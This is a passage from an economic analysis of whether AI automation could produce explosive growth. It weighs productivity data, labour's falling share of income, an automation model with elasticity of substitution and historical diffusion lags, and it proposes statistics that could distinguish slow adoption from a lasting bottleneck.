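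A higher productivity figure would not necessarily reflect new technology. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* points out that output per hour also rises when firms cut surplus hours after a downturn. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, joked in February that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". Weak figures could also mislead, because the benefits of a new technology may be delayed. Fortune (2026) describes this pattern as a "J-curve", in which firms first spend heavily on the technology and see its benefits only later.

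The data on pay fit Davidson's theory best. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that wages and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. That put 2026 on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which their share was below half. Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) calls a falling labour share the "surefire marker" that firms are adopting AI agents.

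That is too confident, because labour's share was already falling before AI agents existed. The rest of national income also includes some taxes and the earnings of the self-employed, so it does not all go to the owners of capital. Even if it did, and capital's share kept rising at the rate Nordhaus measured, almost half a percentage point a year, it would take more than 60 years to get from half to his 80% threshold.

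### Delay or lasting bottleneck?

AI has improved very quickly while the economy has grown at close to its usual pace, and both sides can explain this. Suppose that AI makes another 2% of the economy's original work free each year, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of one half and nothing else changing. After ten years, 20% of the work is free and output is 25% higher, which adds only 2.3% a year to growth. After 40 years, 80% is free and output is five times as high. Until then, growth is the same whether automation will continue or stop at 80%. If it stops, the extra growth disappears. If it continues, output doubles in the next five years and rises another fivefold in the four years after that, at almost 50% a year.

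Earlier technologies also took a long time to affect the whole economy. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main power source in American industry until about 1920, as Inference Magazine notes. A few years of ordinary growth are therefore weak evidence for a lasting bottleneck. If productivity were still growing by 2% a year after two decades of cheap and capable AI, that would be much stronger evidence.

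Some statistics could distinguish the two explanations sooner. One is the share of remaining human work that machines take over each year. A rise from the historical 1.7% to 4% or more would suggest that past growth was a poor guide, especially if machines were taking over care, construction and laboratory work as well as programming. Another is productivity in industries that use AI. If firms were only slow to adopt AI, productivity in those industries should keep rising after the data-centre boom ends.

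Income shares could also help show whether AI has run into a lasting bottleneck. If it has, AI services should become so cheap that they make up a shrinking part of the economy, as computers have since 2000, and people who do the remaining tasks would receive a growing share of income. If automation keeps spreading, capital's share should rise faster and faster.

One of the new indicators from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab may be the most direct test of Davidson's loop. It measures the share of each dollar spent on electronics that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers, counted across the whole supply chain. At 100%, machines could build more machines without human labour. In July 2026 the share was flat or falling slightly.
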